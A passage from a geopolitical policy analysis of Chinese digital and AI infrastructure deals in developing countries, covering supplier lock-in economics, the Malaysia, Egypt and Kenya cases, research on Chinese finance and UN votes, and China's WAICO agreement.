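Thibaut also says that Chinese firms control 57 percent of cloud clusters in Indonesia and the entire market in Malaysia, Thailand and the Philippines. The Malaysian figure is hard to reconcile with the large American investment in data centers there, and may cover only certain kinds of cluster or an earlier year. It is therefore poor evidence that Malaysians have no alternative to a Chinese cloud.

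With AI chips, lock-in comes from the code written for them. Programs written in a common framework such as PyTorch can move to another maker's chips with moderate work, because the framework handles most of the differences. Programs that call a chip's own functions directly, usually to gain speed, need rewriting and testing. A laboratory that trains large models has a lot of such code and a tax office that runs a chatbot has almost none, so the same 2,000 Ascend chips would tie the laboratory to Huawei much more closely.

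Downloaded models are the easiest layer to replace. Many suppliers use the same interface format, so connecting an application to a different model may take a day, though testing it takes longer. A ministry that has adapted a model with its own documents can reuse them to adapt another. Language can narrow the choice, however. Alibaba's Qwen3 models reportedly support 119 languages and dialects, including Burmese and Urdu, compared with 12 for Llama 4, an American open-weight model of 2025. Applications are also fairly easy to move if their developers used open database formats and avoided features that only one cloud offers.

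A shortage of trained local staff can create dependence, but it is easy to overlook because staff don't appear on an equipment list. Tanzania's Chinese-financed national broadband network extended coverage, but Thibaut notes that local firms mostly did low-value work and that limited training left gaps in the country's ability to run the network. Training can also create dependence if it teaches only one company's products. In July 2026 Malaysia's National Cyber Security Agency signed a memorandum with Huawei on cryptographic tools, joint research and staff training, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Inks Deal for Crypto Tools and Infrastructure Build-out with Malaysian Government* (2026). Officials who learn to secure a network with Huawei's methods may approve its later products more readily.

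### When it pays to switch

A host should change supplier only if the advantage of the alternative, in today's money, exceeds the cost of the change. If the alternative is better by *A* dollars a year for *T* years and the discount rate is *r*, the rule is:

*A*/(1 + *r*) + *A*/(1 + *r*)² + … + *A*/(1 + *r*)^*T* > equipment + data migration + retraining + downtime + contract penalties

The cost of switching does not include money already spent on the old system or the loan that paid for it, because the government must repay the loan whether or not it switches.

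Suppose a government runs its ministries' systems on a Chinese supplier's cloud platform, and a rival's platform would save it $6 million a year for eight years. At a discount rate of 8 percent, those savings are worth $34.5 million today. These figures are illustrative.

| | In the middle of the contract | When the contract ends and the servers are worn out |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of new equipment | $22 million | None, since the government must buy servers anyway |
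| Data migration | $5 million | $5 million |
| Retraining | $4 million | $4 million |
| Downtime | $3 million | $3 million |
| Contract penalties | $6 million | None |
| Total cost of switching | $40 million | $12 million |
| Value today of the savings | $34.5 million | $34.5 million |
| Better choice | Stay | Switch |

In the middle of the contract, switching would pay only if the rival's offer were better by about $7 million a year. The existing supplier could therefore raise its annual price by almost $1 million without losing the customer. At the end of the contract, an advantage of $2.1 million a year would be enough. A government can weaken lock-in by timing its large purchases so that its contracts end when its equipment is due for replacement.

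The supplier has an interest in preventing that moment. If the ministries' programs depended on its special features, and rewriting those programs cost more than another $22.5 million, the government would stay even at the end of the contract. A government short of money that had to discount at 15 percent would value the same savings at only $26.9 million, so poorer countries are easier to lock in even when the equipment is identical.

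### What a supplier could threaten

A supplier that locks in a customer can charge it more, but to force a policy change it must credibly threaten to cut the customer off. Switching costs alone may not make that threat credible. In the example, a supplier that ended the service mid-contract could hardly charge the government a penalty for leaving. The forced switch to another supplier would cost the government $34 million and bring savings worth $34.5 million, so the government would roughly break even.

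The damage would come from the sudden outage. If the ministries' systems were worth $5 million a month and a replacement took six months, the government would lose $30 million, ten times what it would lose to downtime in a planned move. Backup copies of data, spare parts and engineers who can run the system without the supplier would therefore protect a host against threats better than a discount would.

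Much public discussion of Chinese coercion through digital supply concerns what Beijing could do. Gorsky notes that the US government's 2025 threat assessment named Chinese actors' ability to disrupt foreign telecommunications as a tool of coercion. But hackers could do that without an equipment maker's help, so the assessment is weak evidence that a supplier would withdraw its support.

The well-documented Chinese threats and refusals, such as those over Argentina's railway loan, the SeaMeWe-6 cable and the South China Sea, concerned money and permits. None cut off a digital service that a country was already using. A private warning about software updates might never become public, so the record probably understates how often suppliers or officials make such threats.

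A host that relies on Huawei also faces a risk from American controls, which can limit the parts and manufacturing tools Huawei gets and therefore its ability to supply upgrades. Gorsky argues that African governments chose Chinese equipment on sensible terms in the 2010s, before anyone could know how much of a problem the supplier's nationality would become.

### What African governments can control

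Garcia and Marino (2026), who teach at the US Army War College, argue in *China and African Sovereignty* that African governments are not passive buyers. They accept that Huawei has signed more than 70 cloud and e-government deals in 41 countries, 36 percent of them in sub-Saharan Africa, but argue that the number of contracts is poor evidence of who sets the rules. Kenya, Rwanda and Zambia all require companies to store certain data in the country. Kenya, which based its law largely on the European Union's, applies its rules to both American cloud companies and Chinese telecommunications firms. Nigeria's legislature has advanced a bill that would require foreign AI systems to be registered and approved before they could be used there.

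This is good evidence that Chinese equipment has not brought Chinese law with it, but weaker evidence against lock-in, because a government can regulate a supplier strictly and still be unable to afford to replace it. A local storage law keeps records within reach of the national courts but does not make them easier to move to another supplier's system. It can also reduce the choice of suppliers, since a cloud company with no data center in the country cannot compete.

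Garcia and Marino also concede that this power is uneven. It is greatest in countries with working regulators, such as Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa and Rwanda, and much smaller in those with coups or civil wars. Even in countries with working regulators, passing a law is easier than enforcing it against the company that maintains the network.

A government can limit dependence more directly by splitting its purchases between suppliers, insisting on open data formats, or requiring the supplier to help with an eventual move to another system. It can also take a share of the business. According to Thibaut, Alibaba licensed its technology to a Saudi cloud company in which Saudi Telecom holds a 55 percent stake and leads operations. That gives the Saudi side control over staff and customers, though it still depends on Alibaba for the core software.

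Thibaut's account is compatible with Garcia and Marino's if lock-in works mainly within a layer, but the two conflict over what happens between layers. If lock-in is as cumulative as Thibaut suggests, countries with many Huawei networks should tend to buy AI data centers and chips from Huawei too. Recent purchases in Malaysia, Egypt and Kenya allow a rough test of this.

### Malaysia's national AI project

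Malaysia plans to spend 2 billion ringgit, about $494 million, on AI systems that keep national data under domestic control. State-linked Telekom Malaysia manages the project, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that the government was leaning toward Huawei's Ascend 910C (carried by Deccan Chronicle as *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning*). If it chooses that chip, Malaysia would be the first foreign government known to have openly chosen Chinese AI accelerators over American ones.

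Washington had already warned buyers about the 910C. Stan (2026), in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*, points out that no government has yet tested that warning by publicly ignoring it. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian version of the Bloomberg report, someone familiar with the discussions said Malaysia regarded the choice as purely commercial. This position also let Malaysia consider Huawei without appearing to side with China.

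Malaysia had not signed anything by September 8, 2026, when Wang (2026) reported in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* that the government had not announced a supplier and that the number of chips was unclear. The government does not seem to have made a public decision since.

The American rule of November 2026 makes Huawei a riskier choice for Malaysia, because advanced American chips sent there now generally need a license. In the first nine months of the year, Malaysia approved data center and cloud investment worth about 60 times the budget of the national AI project. A government would need a very good offer from Huawei to risk American retaliation against an industry of that size.

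Price, availability and the wish for a second supplier are more plausible reasons for Malaysia's interest in Huawei than lock-in. Malaysia's commercial data centers already use large numbers of Nvidia chips, so the engineers there are more likely to know Nvidia's software than Huawei's. Considering Huawei could also help Malaysia get better terms from American companies, whether or not it buys Huawei's Ascend chips.

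### Egypt's government AI data centers

In response to an Egyptian government tender, Huawei proposed supplying 1,408 of its Ascend 950 chips for training AI models and another 600 chips, either Ascend 950s or older 910Bs, for running them. It would build the data centers in twelve months. According to *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* (Adeli, 2026), the systems would serve the military, surveillance and public services, including the national population database and civil registry. A chip supplier might also provide the cloud software, security, maintenance and later upgrades, and a government would be especially reluctant to move its civil registry to another supplier.

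Huawei's bid became public on August 26, 2026. By then, the US State Department was assembling a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft, as Stan (2026) reported in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*. On September 1, Xi arrived in Cairo for his first visit in ten years, and he and President Abdel Fattah al-Sisi agreed to expand cooperation on AI.

On September 9, however, Egypt's communications minister announced a $1 billion AI data center with Nvidia technology. *Egypte zet stap naar eerste AI-datacenter met Nvidia* (Nieuws.nl, 2026), a Dutch version of a Bloomberg story, reports that Huawei's bid had prompted Washington to promote the competing American offer. The minister had also met Heka Data and a group of American data center developers (Telecompaper, *Egypt meets Heka Data and US consortium over integrated data centre*). By September 24 his ministry was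 preparing a memorandum with Nvidia on computing, skills and start-ups (Whitehead, 2026, *Egypt and NVIDIA Prepare AI Cooperation MoU Covering Compute, Skills and Startups*).

Another project followed in November. The American company Aedan Looking Glass and the Saudi-backed developer Magnom Properties plan a $750 million AI data center in Egypt's new administrative capital, according to XOL Africa's *US firms partner on $750mn AI data centre in Egypt's New Capital* (2026).

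It is unclear whether Huawei has lost the original tender. The American-backed center is far larger, with a target capacity of 200 megawatts according to an AFP report in Al Bayan (2026). Huawei's 2,008 chips would need only about 3 megawatts if each used as much power as the chips in its 384-chip systems. Egypt could build both, and might want to keep military and registry work separate from a commercial center.

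The $1 billion also looks too small for 200 megawatts of AI computing. That much power could run about 140,000 Nvidia H100s, which would cost $3.5 billion at an assumed $25,000 each. The announced sum probably covers the building or a first phase. Egypt has attracted announcements from American companies, but it does not yet have the computing power.

Even so, the case is evidence against strong cumulative lock-in. Huawei has worked on Egypt's telecommunications for years, yet the government turned to American technology for its first large AI center. Vivian Lee's *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (2026) finds a similar pattern across the region. Chinese technology companies have signed dozens of agreements in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates since 2018, but the largest with a published value is a $206 million joint venture. Many of the projects are for surveillance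 and smart cities, while American companies have won the much larger contracts for AI computing.

### Kenya's failed American alternative

Kenya already had a Huawei-built data center and fiber network when Microsoft and G42, an AI company backed by the state of Abu Dhabi, proposed a $1 billion data center there. The existing equipment evidently did not stop Kenya from considering other suppliers. But *China's Digital Silk Road tightens grip on Africa* (Akwagyiram, May 2026) reports that remarks by President William Ruto confirmed the project will not go ahead.

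Akwagyiram gives general reasons why Western projects struggle in Africa. Investors consider the continent risky, so developers pay more to borrow, and customers have less money to spend on the service. Chinese companies, by contrast, can offer their equipment with cheap state credit. These reasons are plausible, but they don't establish why this particular project ended.

Kenya's treasury must repay the Konza loan regardless of what the data center earns, but a private investor in a much larger center would have needed confidence that someone would pay for the computing. Kenya could have promised to buy capacity or guaranteed the company's income, but it would then have taken on much of the risk that private investment was supposed to remove.

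The failure also weakens Kenya's position with other suppliers. Garcia and Marino argue that African governments can play competing offers off against one another, and Egypt's experience supports this. But a rival offer is much less useful in bargaining once everyone knows the rival has withdrawn. Akwagyiram expects governments across Africa to rely heavily on a few firms for maintenance, upgrades and training, and considers American alternatives rare.

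### The American offers

To make American alternatives more common, President Donald Trump ordered the Commerce Department in July 2025 to set up the American AI Exports Program. The program invites groups of companies to propose complete packages of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications, and selected packages can receive federal financing and diplomatic support. The aim is to match the convenience of a Chinese supplier that delivers everything in one contract. The State Department's offer to Egypt, which included Microsoft and chips from Nvidia and AMD, was similar.

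The United States also offers easier access to chips. In July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the United Arab Emirates into the group of countries that includes America's core allies, which cleared sales of Nvidia and AMD chips to G42, according to Adeli. Adeli describes this as a shift from fixed tiers to access that each government negotiates. Negotiated access gives a country like Egypt something to bargain for, but Washington can also withdraw that access.

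For networks, the main instrument is development finance. Just before the Africa Tech Festival in Cape Town in November 2026, the US Development Finance Corporation, a government investor, announced a large investment in African digital infrastructure. Schutters (2026), in *US-China battle for African connectivity comes to Cape Town*, sees the deal as part of an effort to make such finance a main tool of American commercial diplomacy. Thibaut cites a US government audit which found that the United States provided $76 billion for infrastructure in five sectors between 2013 and 2021, compared with $679 billion from China.

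American money can affect a particular decision without matching China's total. In the worked example, the government stayed with its supplier because switching cost $5.5 million more than it was worth. A $6 million grant toward new servers would have made switching worthwhile. Replacing a network core or a large body of chip-specific code would take a much bigger subsidy, so American finance will probably have the most effect on new projects, where the host has nothing to replace.

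A government that accepts an American offer gains a second supplier but also comes to depend on it. Egypt would need licensed American chips for its large center and, if it also accepted Huawei's bid, Chinese engineers and spare parts for its smaller ones. It could still move some work between the large center and the smaller ones if its developers had avoided code that runs on only one maker's chips.

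## Whether Chinese money has changed what partner governments do

A loan or a data center gives China influence only if the partner government then does something it would not otherwise have done. Researchers have looked for such changes mainly in the UN General Assembly, where almost every country votes on dozens of resolutions a year. They have found some changes in voting, but a government gives up very little by voting with China, and governments already friendly to China tend to receive more of its money.

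### Trade and votes at the United Nations

Gustavo Flores-Macías and Sarah Kreps, political scientists at Cornell University, compared African and Latin American countries' trade with China to their UN General Assembly votes on human rights between 1992 and 2006. China's own position on human rights hardly changed in that period, so any country whose votes came closer to China's had changed its own position. According to The Journalist's Resource's *Foreign policy and trade*, a 1 percent increase in trade with China brought a country's votes 0.02 percent closer to China's. A country that doubled its trade would move only 1 or 2 percent closer. The effect was larger where trade with China mattered more to the partner, and a typical increase in its importance raised agreement by 12 percent. Flores-Macías and Kreps caution that General Assembly votes are nonbinding, so they may be a poor guide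 to what a government would do when it had something significant to lose.

Kastner (2016), in *Buying Influence?*, studied decisions that matter more to Beijing, namely whether countries supported China's positions on Taiwan and Tibet and whether they recognized China as a market economy. That recognition makes it harder for a country to put extra duties on cheap Chinese goods. Countries that depended more on trade with China were more likely to grant market economy status. The evidence on Taiwan and Tibet was ambiguous.

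Wang, Pearson and Kastner (2023), in *Do China's Foreign Economic Ties Lead to Influence Abroad?*, studied how governments responded to China's security law for Hong Kong and its treatment of Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang. They found that countries with closer economic ties to China were less likely to criticize it, and in some cases more likely to support it. But the effect varied a good deal with the kind of tie, and a country's level of democracy and development mattered more.

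In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against holding a debate on Xinjiang. An analysis of the vote by the East-West Center (2023), a research institute in Honolulu, found that democracy, NATO membership and Chinese arms deliveries helped explain how countries voted, but that Belt and Road membership had no robust effect. Montenegro, a NATO member, voted for the debate even though it owed China Eximbank nearly $1 billion for a motorway.

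### Whether the money or the friendship came first

Comparing two countries' votes and Chinese funding can't show whether the money changed how they voted. Suppose one country votes with China 80 percent of the time and receives $200 million, while another votes with China 60 percent of the time and receives $50 million. The money may have bought the extra votes, or the first country may have voted that way for decades, and China may have rewarded it or found it easier to deal with.

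There is good evidence that China gives more aid to countries that vote with it. *Apples and Dragon Fruits* (Dreher, Fuchs and colleagues, 2016) used AidData's records to study how China distributed aid and loans among 50 African countries from 2000. It related each year's Chinese finance to the country's UN General Assembly votes, trade and other characteristics in the year before. A country whose votes were 0.1 closer to China's, on a scale from 0 to 1, received 51 percent more in grants. Less generous finance, such as export credits, rose by 0.7 percent for each 1 percent of extra trade, and oil producers received far more of it than other countries.

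Dreher and colleagues expected this difference because a donor can ask for a larger favor when a deal contains a larger gift. By that reasoning, a cheap loan like the one for Kenya's data center should win China a larger favor than market-rate credit would, but a smaller one than a grant would. Grants made up only about a tenth of Chinese finance in their data.

One result from Dreher and colleagues fits poorly with the idea that China pays for votes. African countries with a temporary seat on the UN Security Council, where a vote matters most, received about 95 percent less Chinese aid than others. They interpret this as punishment for doing favors for Western donors, who tend to pay temporary members more. That may be right, but a government buying votes would also have reason to offer these members more.

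*International Friends and Enemies*, by Kleinman, Liu and Redding, finds that countries move politically toward the partners they come to depend on economically. To test whether economic ties cause this shift, the paper uses two changes that strengthened ties for reasons unrelated to political friendship: China's rise in the world economy and the falling cost of air travel. This is probably the best evidence of cause and effect, but it concerns trade rather than loans.

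The evidence on Chinese finance itself is mixed. In *Hidden Strings Attached?*, Raess, Ren and Wagner (2022) found that commercially oriented Chinese aid led recipients to align with China at the UN, but only under certain conditions. Lang and Steinert found that countries that received Chinese aid and bailouts were more likely to vote with China on illiberal resolutions in the Human Rights Council, while diplomatic and cultural programs made no difference.

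*Chinese Official Lending and Bilateral Political Alignment*, by contrast, compares African votes with Chinese loans to governments between 2000 and 2020 and finds that lending had a "negative but limited" effect on support for China. It tries to remove the influence of friendship with China by predicting new loans from each country's Chinese debt as a share of its economy. But friendship may also have contributed to that debt, so the correction is probably incomplete. Loans that a country struggles to repay may also create less goodwill than gifts.

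*Shifting political influence?* (Steinwand 2024) found that countries that owed much more to China than to Western lenders moved away from China's positions in UN votes when they defaulted. The study compared each country with itself over time from 1990 to 2020, after allowing for changes in the UN's agenda that affected every country. Steinwand's explanation is that China rarely writes off debt, so a government in trouble needs help from the International Monetary Fund and Western creditors and adjusts its votes accordingly.

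Friendship with China could also distort this result, but Steinwand argues that it would more likely hide the effect than create it, because China's friends borrow more from China and are therefore more likely to default. He also got similar results, with some caveats, when he used movements in the US dollar to predict which countries would default. If he is right, a large debt to China does not reliably secure the borrower's support, and is least reliable when the borrower is desperate.

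The Belt and Road Initiative as a whole seems to have kept friendly governments aligned with China without winning over many others. *Blame It on China? (2025)* examines UN General Assembly votes from 1980 to 2024 and finds a move toward Beijing in 2013 that soon faded. Xi announced the Initiative only that autumn, so its projects can hardly have caused the move. Participants later stayed closer to China than other countries did, but mostly because the others moved away. Oliver and Jungdahl (2023), in *Measuring the Influence of China's Belt and Road Initiative*, combined UN votes with opinion polls and concluded that China's relative influence was declining.

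*What really influences United Nations voting on Ukraine?* (Amighini and Garcia-Herrero, 2023) found that Belt and Road membership influenced votes on Russia's invasion. Trade and defense agreements with Russia also mattered, so it is hard to say how many of the neutral votes were due to Beijing.

### Digital loans and a Chinese plan for the internet

Almost all of these studies combine data centers with roads, dams and trade. *China's Digital Silk Road in Africa and the Future of Internet Governance* (Tugendhat and Voo, 2021) seems to be the only one that separates digital loans and compares them with a political outcome. Tugendhat and Voo identified 90 Chinese loans to Africa between 2000 and 2019 for projects such as fiber networks, data centers and video surveillance, then checked which countries had supported a Chinese proposal at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the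 UN agency that sets technical standards for telecommunications.

Huawei and other Chinese organizations wanted the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) to develop "New IP", a possible replacement for the rules that computers use to exchange data over the internet. Critics feared it would give governments more control over users. In July 2020, ten African countries submitted a joint statement supporting it. Someone had presumably encouraged them, since it was the first time in 11 years that a group of African countries had supported a Chinese proposal in the relevant part of the ITU, and two of them, Tanzania and South Sudan, had never submitted anything there before.

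Tugendhat and Voo found very little relationship between the loans and signing the statement. Eight of the ten signatories had received digital loans, but many more borrowers did not sign, including Ethiopia, which had borrowed by far the most, at more than $3.5 billion.

Their country lists suggest a somewhat stronger link than this conclusion does. Of the roughly 31 African countries that had received digital loans, 8 signed (26 percent). Of the 23 or so that had not, 2 signed (9 percent). With so few signatures, the difference could easily be chance. It also depends on whether Côte d'Ivoire is counted as a borrower, since it appears as one in the charts but not in the text. Even if the difference is real, about three quarters of the borrowers did not sign a statement that would have required almost nothing of them.

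### How El Salvador switched from Taiwan to Beijing

The clearest political concession China has bought is diplomatic recognition. Beijing considers Taiwan part of China and will not have formal relations with a government that recognizes Taiwan as a separate state. A government that switches recognition from Taiwan to Beijing gains access to Chinese aid and loans, which Beijing usually withholds until then.

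Dreher and colleagues estimate that African countries that did not recognize Taiwan received 2,763 percent more Chinese finance, or nearly 29 times as much, as those that did. Burkina Faso, the Gambia, São Tomé and Príncipe, and Swaziland recognized Taiwan throughout 2000 to 2011 and received none. Chad received none from 2000 to 2005 and got its first after restoring relations with Beijing in August 2006. China also had a commercial reason to lend to Chad, which produces oil, but recognition came first. Beijing does make exceptions. It supported the construction of a bridge in Senegal in 2004, before Senegal switched recognition from Taiwan.

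El Salvador broke with Taiwan in August 2018. *Dark Path* (Wong and Kenley, 2026) uses AidData's records to list 67 Chinese-backed projects and gifts there between 2018 and 2023. Forty-six were donations of money or goods, 11 were grants, only 4 were loans, and the rest were unclear. The yearly total peaked at 25 in 2020. Wong and Kenley see that year as a good moment for China to establish itself, but many of the donations may have been pandemic supplies.

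Several of the gifts were digital. Soon after the switch, Chinese grants paid for 15,000 laptops for 558 schools. China's embassy gave the culture ministry 322 Huawei tablets in 2020, and in 2023 China's finance ministry contributed $500,000 toward an undersea cable, a tiny fraction of what a large cable costs. The largest gift came in February 2026, when China donated 344,000 laptops and tablets for students. At an assumed $200 each, they would be worth about $69 million. China was evidently still paying to maintain the relationship almost eight years after the switch.

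Wong and Kenley regard the gifts as a threat to El Salvador's security and suggest that China could use the devices to track students, but they offer no evidence that it has. The only things El Salvador is known to have given up are its embassy in Taipei and any further aid from Taiwan. The country remained a partner of the United States. Costa Rica made the same switch from Taipei to Beijing in 2007 and received a 35,000-seat stadium worth $100 million.

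### Why recognition is easier to buy than restraint

Beijing can easily verify that a government has switched recognition from Taiwan, because the switch is public. It can hold back most of the money until the Taiwanese embassy closes, and it will know at once if the government reverses the decision. Nicaragua recognized Beijing in 1985, returned to Taiwan in 1990 and switched again in 2021. A government that has switched recognition also has nothing further to do.

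A government that promised to stay out of frontier AI would have to keep the promise every year, through elections and changes in technology. A training run inside a data center can look much like other heavy computing, and Malaysia's government may not know how many AI chips operate in its territory. Unlike an embassy, frontier AI would also need a definition that both sides agree on and revise as algorithms improve.

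Switching recognition from Taipei to Beijing also requires little sacrifice from the government that does it. Taiwan's remaining partners are mostly small, and a switch seldom affects their defense or their main industries. Beijing values each switch highly because it isolates Taiwan further. A promise of restraint on AI would be worth paying for only if it came from a country able to train a frontier model, and such a country would give up far more by making that promise than Taiwan's partners do by switching recognition.

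### Concessions from cheapest to most expensive

The table ranks what China has obtained by its usual cost to the partner.

| Concession | Example | Cost to the partner | Evidence that Chinese money or trade mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Ten African countries support New IP, 2020 | Almost none | Weak |
| UN vote | Resolutions on human rights | Some irritation in Western capitals | Mixed, with small effects |
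| Diplomatic recognition | El Salvador, 2018 | Taiwan's aid and friendship | Strong |
| Market economy status | Countries that trade heavily with China | Weaker protection against cheap imports | Moderate, for trade |
| Procurement | Kenya's fiber network and data center | Less choice and years of dependence on one supplier | Strong, because the loans required it |
| Security policy | The Philippines in the South China Sea, 2016 | A weaker legal or military position | Plausible, but the change did not last |

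The order is approximate. Choosing Huawei is a small concession for a government that would have chosen it anyway, and recognizing China as a market economy matters more to a country with large factories than to one without. There is strong evidence for concessions of quite different sizes. Beijing does best when it can make the money directly conditional on one visible act, such as signing a contract or closing an embassy.

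Procurement is the largest concession China regularly obtains, but governments that grant it can still disappoint Beijing in other ways, as Egypt did with its Nvidia data center and Vietnam did with its American-backed cable.

The Philippines shows how exchanging security concessions for Chinese money can fail both sides. President Rodrigo Duterte returned from Beijing in October 2016 with promises of about $24 billion in loans and investment, and he set aside an international tribunal's ruling in his country's favor on the South China Sea. He also wanted more distance from Washington, so the money was probably not his only motive. Much of the money never arrived. His successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., invoked the ruling again and in 2023 gave American forces access to four more bases.

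South Korea came closer to making a promise about technology, though the inducement was relief from Chinese economic pressure rather than finance. After Seoul agreed in 2016 to host THAAD, an American missile defense system, China restricted group tours and closed most of the stores in China owned by Lotte, the South Korean company that had provided the land. In October 2017, South Korea's foreign minister said the government was not considering more THAAD batteries and would not join an American regional missile defense network or a military alliance with the United States and Japan. The next day, the two countries announced they would restore normal exchanges.

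South Korea kept the battery it already had. It described its statement as existing policy rather than a promise, and a later government said it was not bound by the statement. Beijing put heavy pressure on South Korea, a large trading partner, for more than a year over equipment that is easy to see from a satellite, but obtained only a declaration about what Seoul did not plan to do.

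## What China asks of its partners on AI

China's main formal request to other governments on AI is to join the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. Members take on few duties, and none of the known duties limits the AI they may develop. Chinese officials have also said for years that every country has a right to AI, so asking partners to give up the most powerful kind would be awkward.

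### What the WAICO agreement requires

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, summarizes the agreement's main articles. Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes: to promote AI that serves people and is available to all, widen cooperation without discrimination, narrow the gap between countries in access to AI, and work jointly on its risks. Article 3 limits the organization to civilian AI. It also lists tasks such as matching members that need AI technology with members that can supply it, coordinating their rules and technical standards, and encouraging open-source development.

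A Council of the members makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. Any state may apply to join, and the agreement sets no criteria. Members pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, and the Council can take their ability to pay into account. To leave, a member must give at least a year's notice and settle its debts.

Magliveras mentions no article that limits members' AI development or makes any benefit conditional on restraint. According to Xinhua, joining does not affect a country's cooperation with third parties and places no "unnecessary" constraints on its AI development. The word "unnecessary" allows limits that members might later consider necessary, presumably for safety.

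The Council could adopt such limits. Magliveras thinks it could issue legally binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty. The Council first seeks consensus. If that fails, it can decide by two thirds of the members present and voting, provided two thirds of all members attend. Since it has 38 members, at least 26 would have to attend, and a disputed decision would need at least 18 votes if nobody abstained.

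China could not pass a WAICO limit on frontier AI alone, and it would have trouble exempting itself, since members are supposed to treat each other as sovereign equals. Chinese companies are by far the most capable AI developers in the organization, so a general limit would affect them first. Beijing could avoid that problem through a private deal with a single borrower. A WAICO limit would also leave a large gap, because a defense ministry's training run would fall outside the organization's civilian scope.

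WAICO may accept money from companies and outside governments if the Council agrees and the money does not distort the organization's purposes. A Chinese cloud company could therefore donate computing power to members through WAICO. But it could hardly require the recipients to stay out of frontier AI, because one of the organization's purposes is to widen access.

The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. China was the first country to ratify it, and Xinhua reports that its legislature did so on November 6, 2026. Magliveras worries that WAICO could start work with just three members. Two of them could hold a valid meeting, and one could pass a decision alone if the other abstained.

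### Which host countries joined

Eight more countries signed within weeks of the ceremony, bringing the total to 37. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists them all. It was published by SESEC, a European project that follows technical standards in China. By November 9 there were 38 founding members, according to Xinhua. The table shows the status of some of the main hosts of Chinese digital infrastructure in SESEC's list.

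| Region | Members | Not members |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Ethiopia, Kenya, Senegal, South Africa, Tanzania, Zambia | Egypt, Nigeria |
| Southeast Asia | Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Vietnam | Singapore, Thailand |
| South Asia and the Gulf | Oman, Pakistan | Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates |
| Latin America | Brazil | Ecuador, El Salvador |

One of the countries in the right-hand column may since have joined as the thirty-eighth member. Kenya, Senegal and Zambia, which borrowed from China Eximbank for their data centers, are all members. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, whose restraint would be worth much more because they can afford very large AI projects, stayed out, as did Egypt. Of the six countries that joined China's first digital economy initiative in 2017, only Laos and Serbia were on the list.

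Members have kept working with Washington. Malaysia signed the agreement in July and four months later told its data centers to comply with American chip rules aimed at Chinese customers. Membership does not require governments to choose between China and the United States, which may be one reason so many were willing to sign.

SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. China accounts for more than two fifths of the members' population. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that official representatives from 102 countries and international organizations attended the conference that followed the signing. Most of the governments that attended had therefore not signed.

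### The offers made in 2026

China's most specific offer is 5,000 places on AI training courses for developing countries over five years, or 1,000 a year. If all of them went to WAICO's other 37 members, each would get about 27 places a year. At an assumed $10,000 per place, the whole program would cost $50 million. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the subsidy in Kenya's loan for a single data center was worth about the same.

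China has also offered open-source models and AI application centers that would help local businesses and ministries use existing technology. None of these offers seems to have a published budget. The models cost Beijing little, since Chinese companies have already paid to train them and anyone can download them.

The offer of computing power would matter most to a country with frontier AI ambitions, but it is also the vaguest. Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls on countries to build data centers, computing capacity, networks and clean power faster, and to support developing countries in particular. It does not specify how many chips anyone will receive or who will pay for them.

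WAICO could turn some of these general offers into projects. Its first priority is training, joint research and technical cooperation, and its second is to match supply with demand. A Zambian hospital that finds a Chinese software company through WAICO, for example, may still have to pay for the software, or its government may have to borrow to buy it.

The commerce ministry has promised easier technology exports for WAICO members. This is the closest thing in Chinese AI policy to an inducement, but a government only has to join WAICO to qualify.

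### Equal rights to develop AI

The ideas behind WAICO go back to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023 at a Belt and Road summit in Beijing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of that initiative. The 2023 text declares that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, have equal rights to develop and use AI. It says that AI suppliers should respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to. It also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt the supply of AI technology.

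Chinese officials have repeated these principles in most of their later statements. The 2025 action plan calls AI an international public good. Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026) reports that Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said in June 2026 that AI was not the exclusive domain of major countries. In July Xi presented WAICO as China's answer to the call of the Global South.

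The principles also serve China's interests. The complaint about monopolies is aimed mainly at the United States and its chip controls. By defending every country's right to develop AI, Beijing defends its own and gains sympathy from governments that fear being left behind.

A request to stay out of frontier AI would contradict almost all of this. The 2023 initiative covers the right to develop AI as well as the right to use it, so a partner that received Chinese models and stopped training its own would give up one of the two rights Beijing says it has. If China kept training frontier models itself, the arrangement would also look very much like the monopoly Beijing accuses Washington of defending. American diplomats would surely point this out to every other WAICO member.

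Beijing could soften the contradiction by presenting the bargain as a sovereign choice, as it does with other agreements, since a country may freely decide not to exercise a right. This would be easier to defend if the request came from the partner. Beijing could also propose a safety limit that applied to everyone, but China would then have to accept it too.

Governments break their own principles when they have enough reason to, and China's draft export controls already fit poorly with its promise of open access. But a ministry can refuse an export license quietly and for technical reasons. A partner's promise of restraint would have to specify what the partner was giving up, and any leak would embarrass both governments.

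### Signs of concern about losing control

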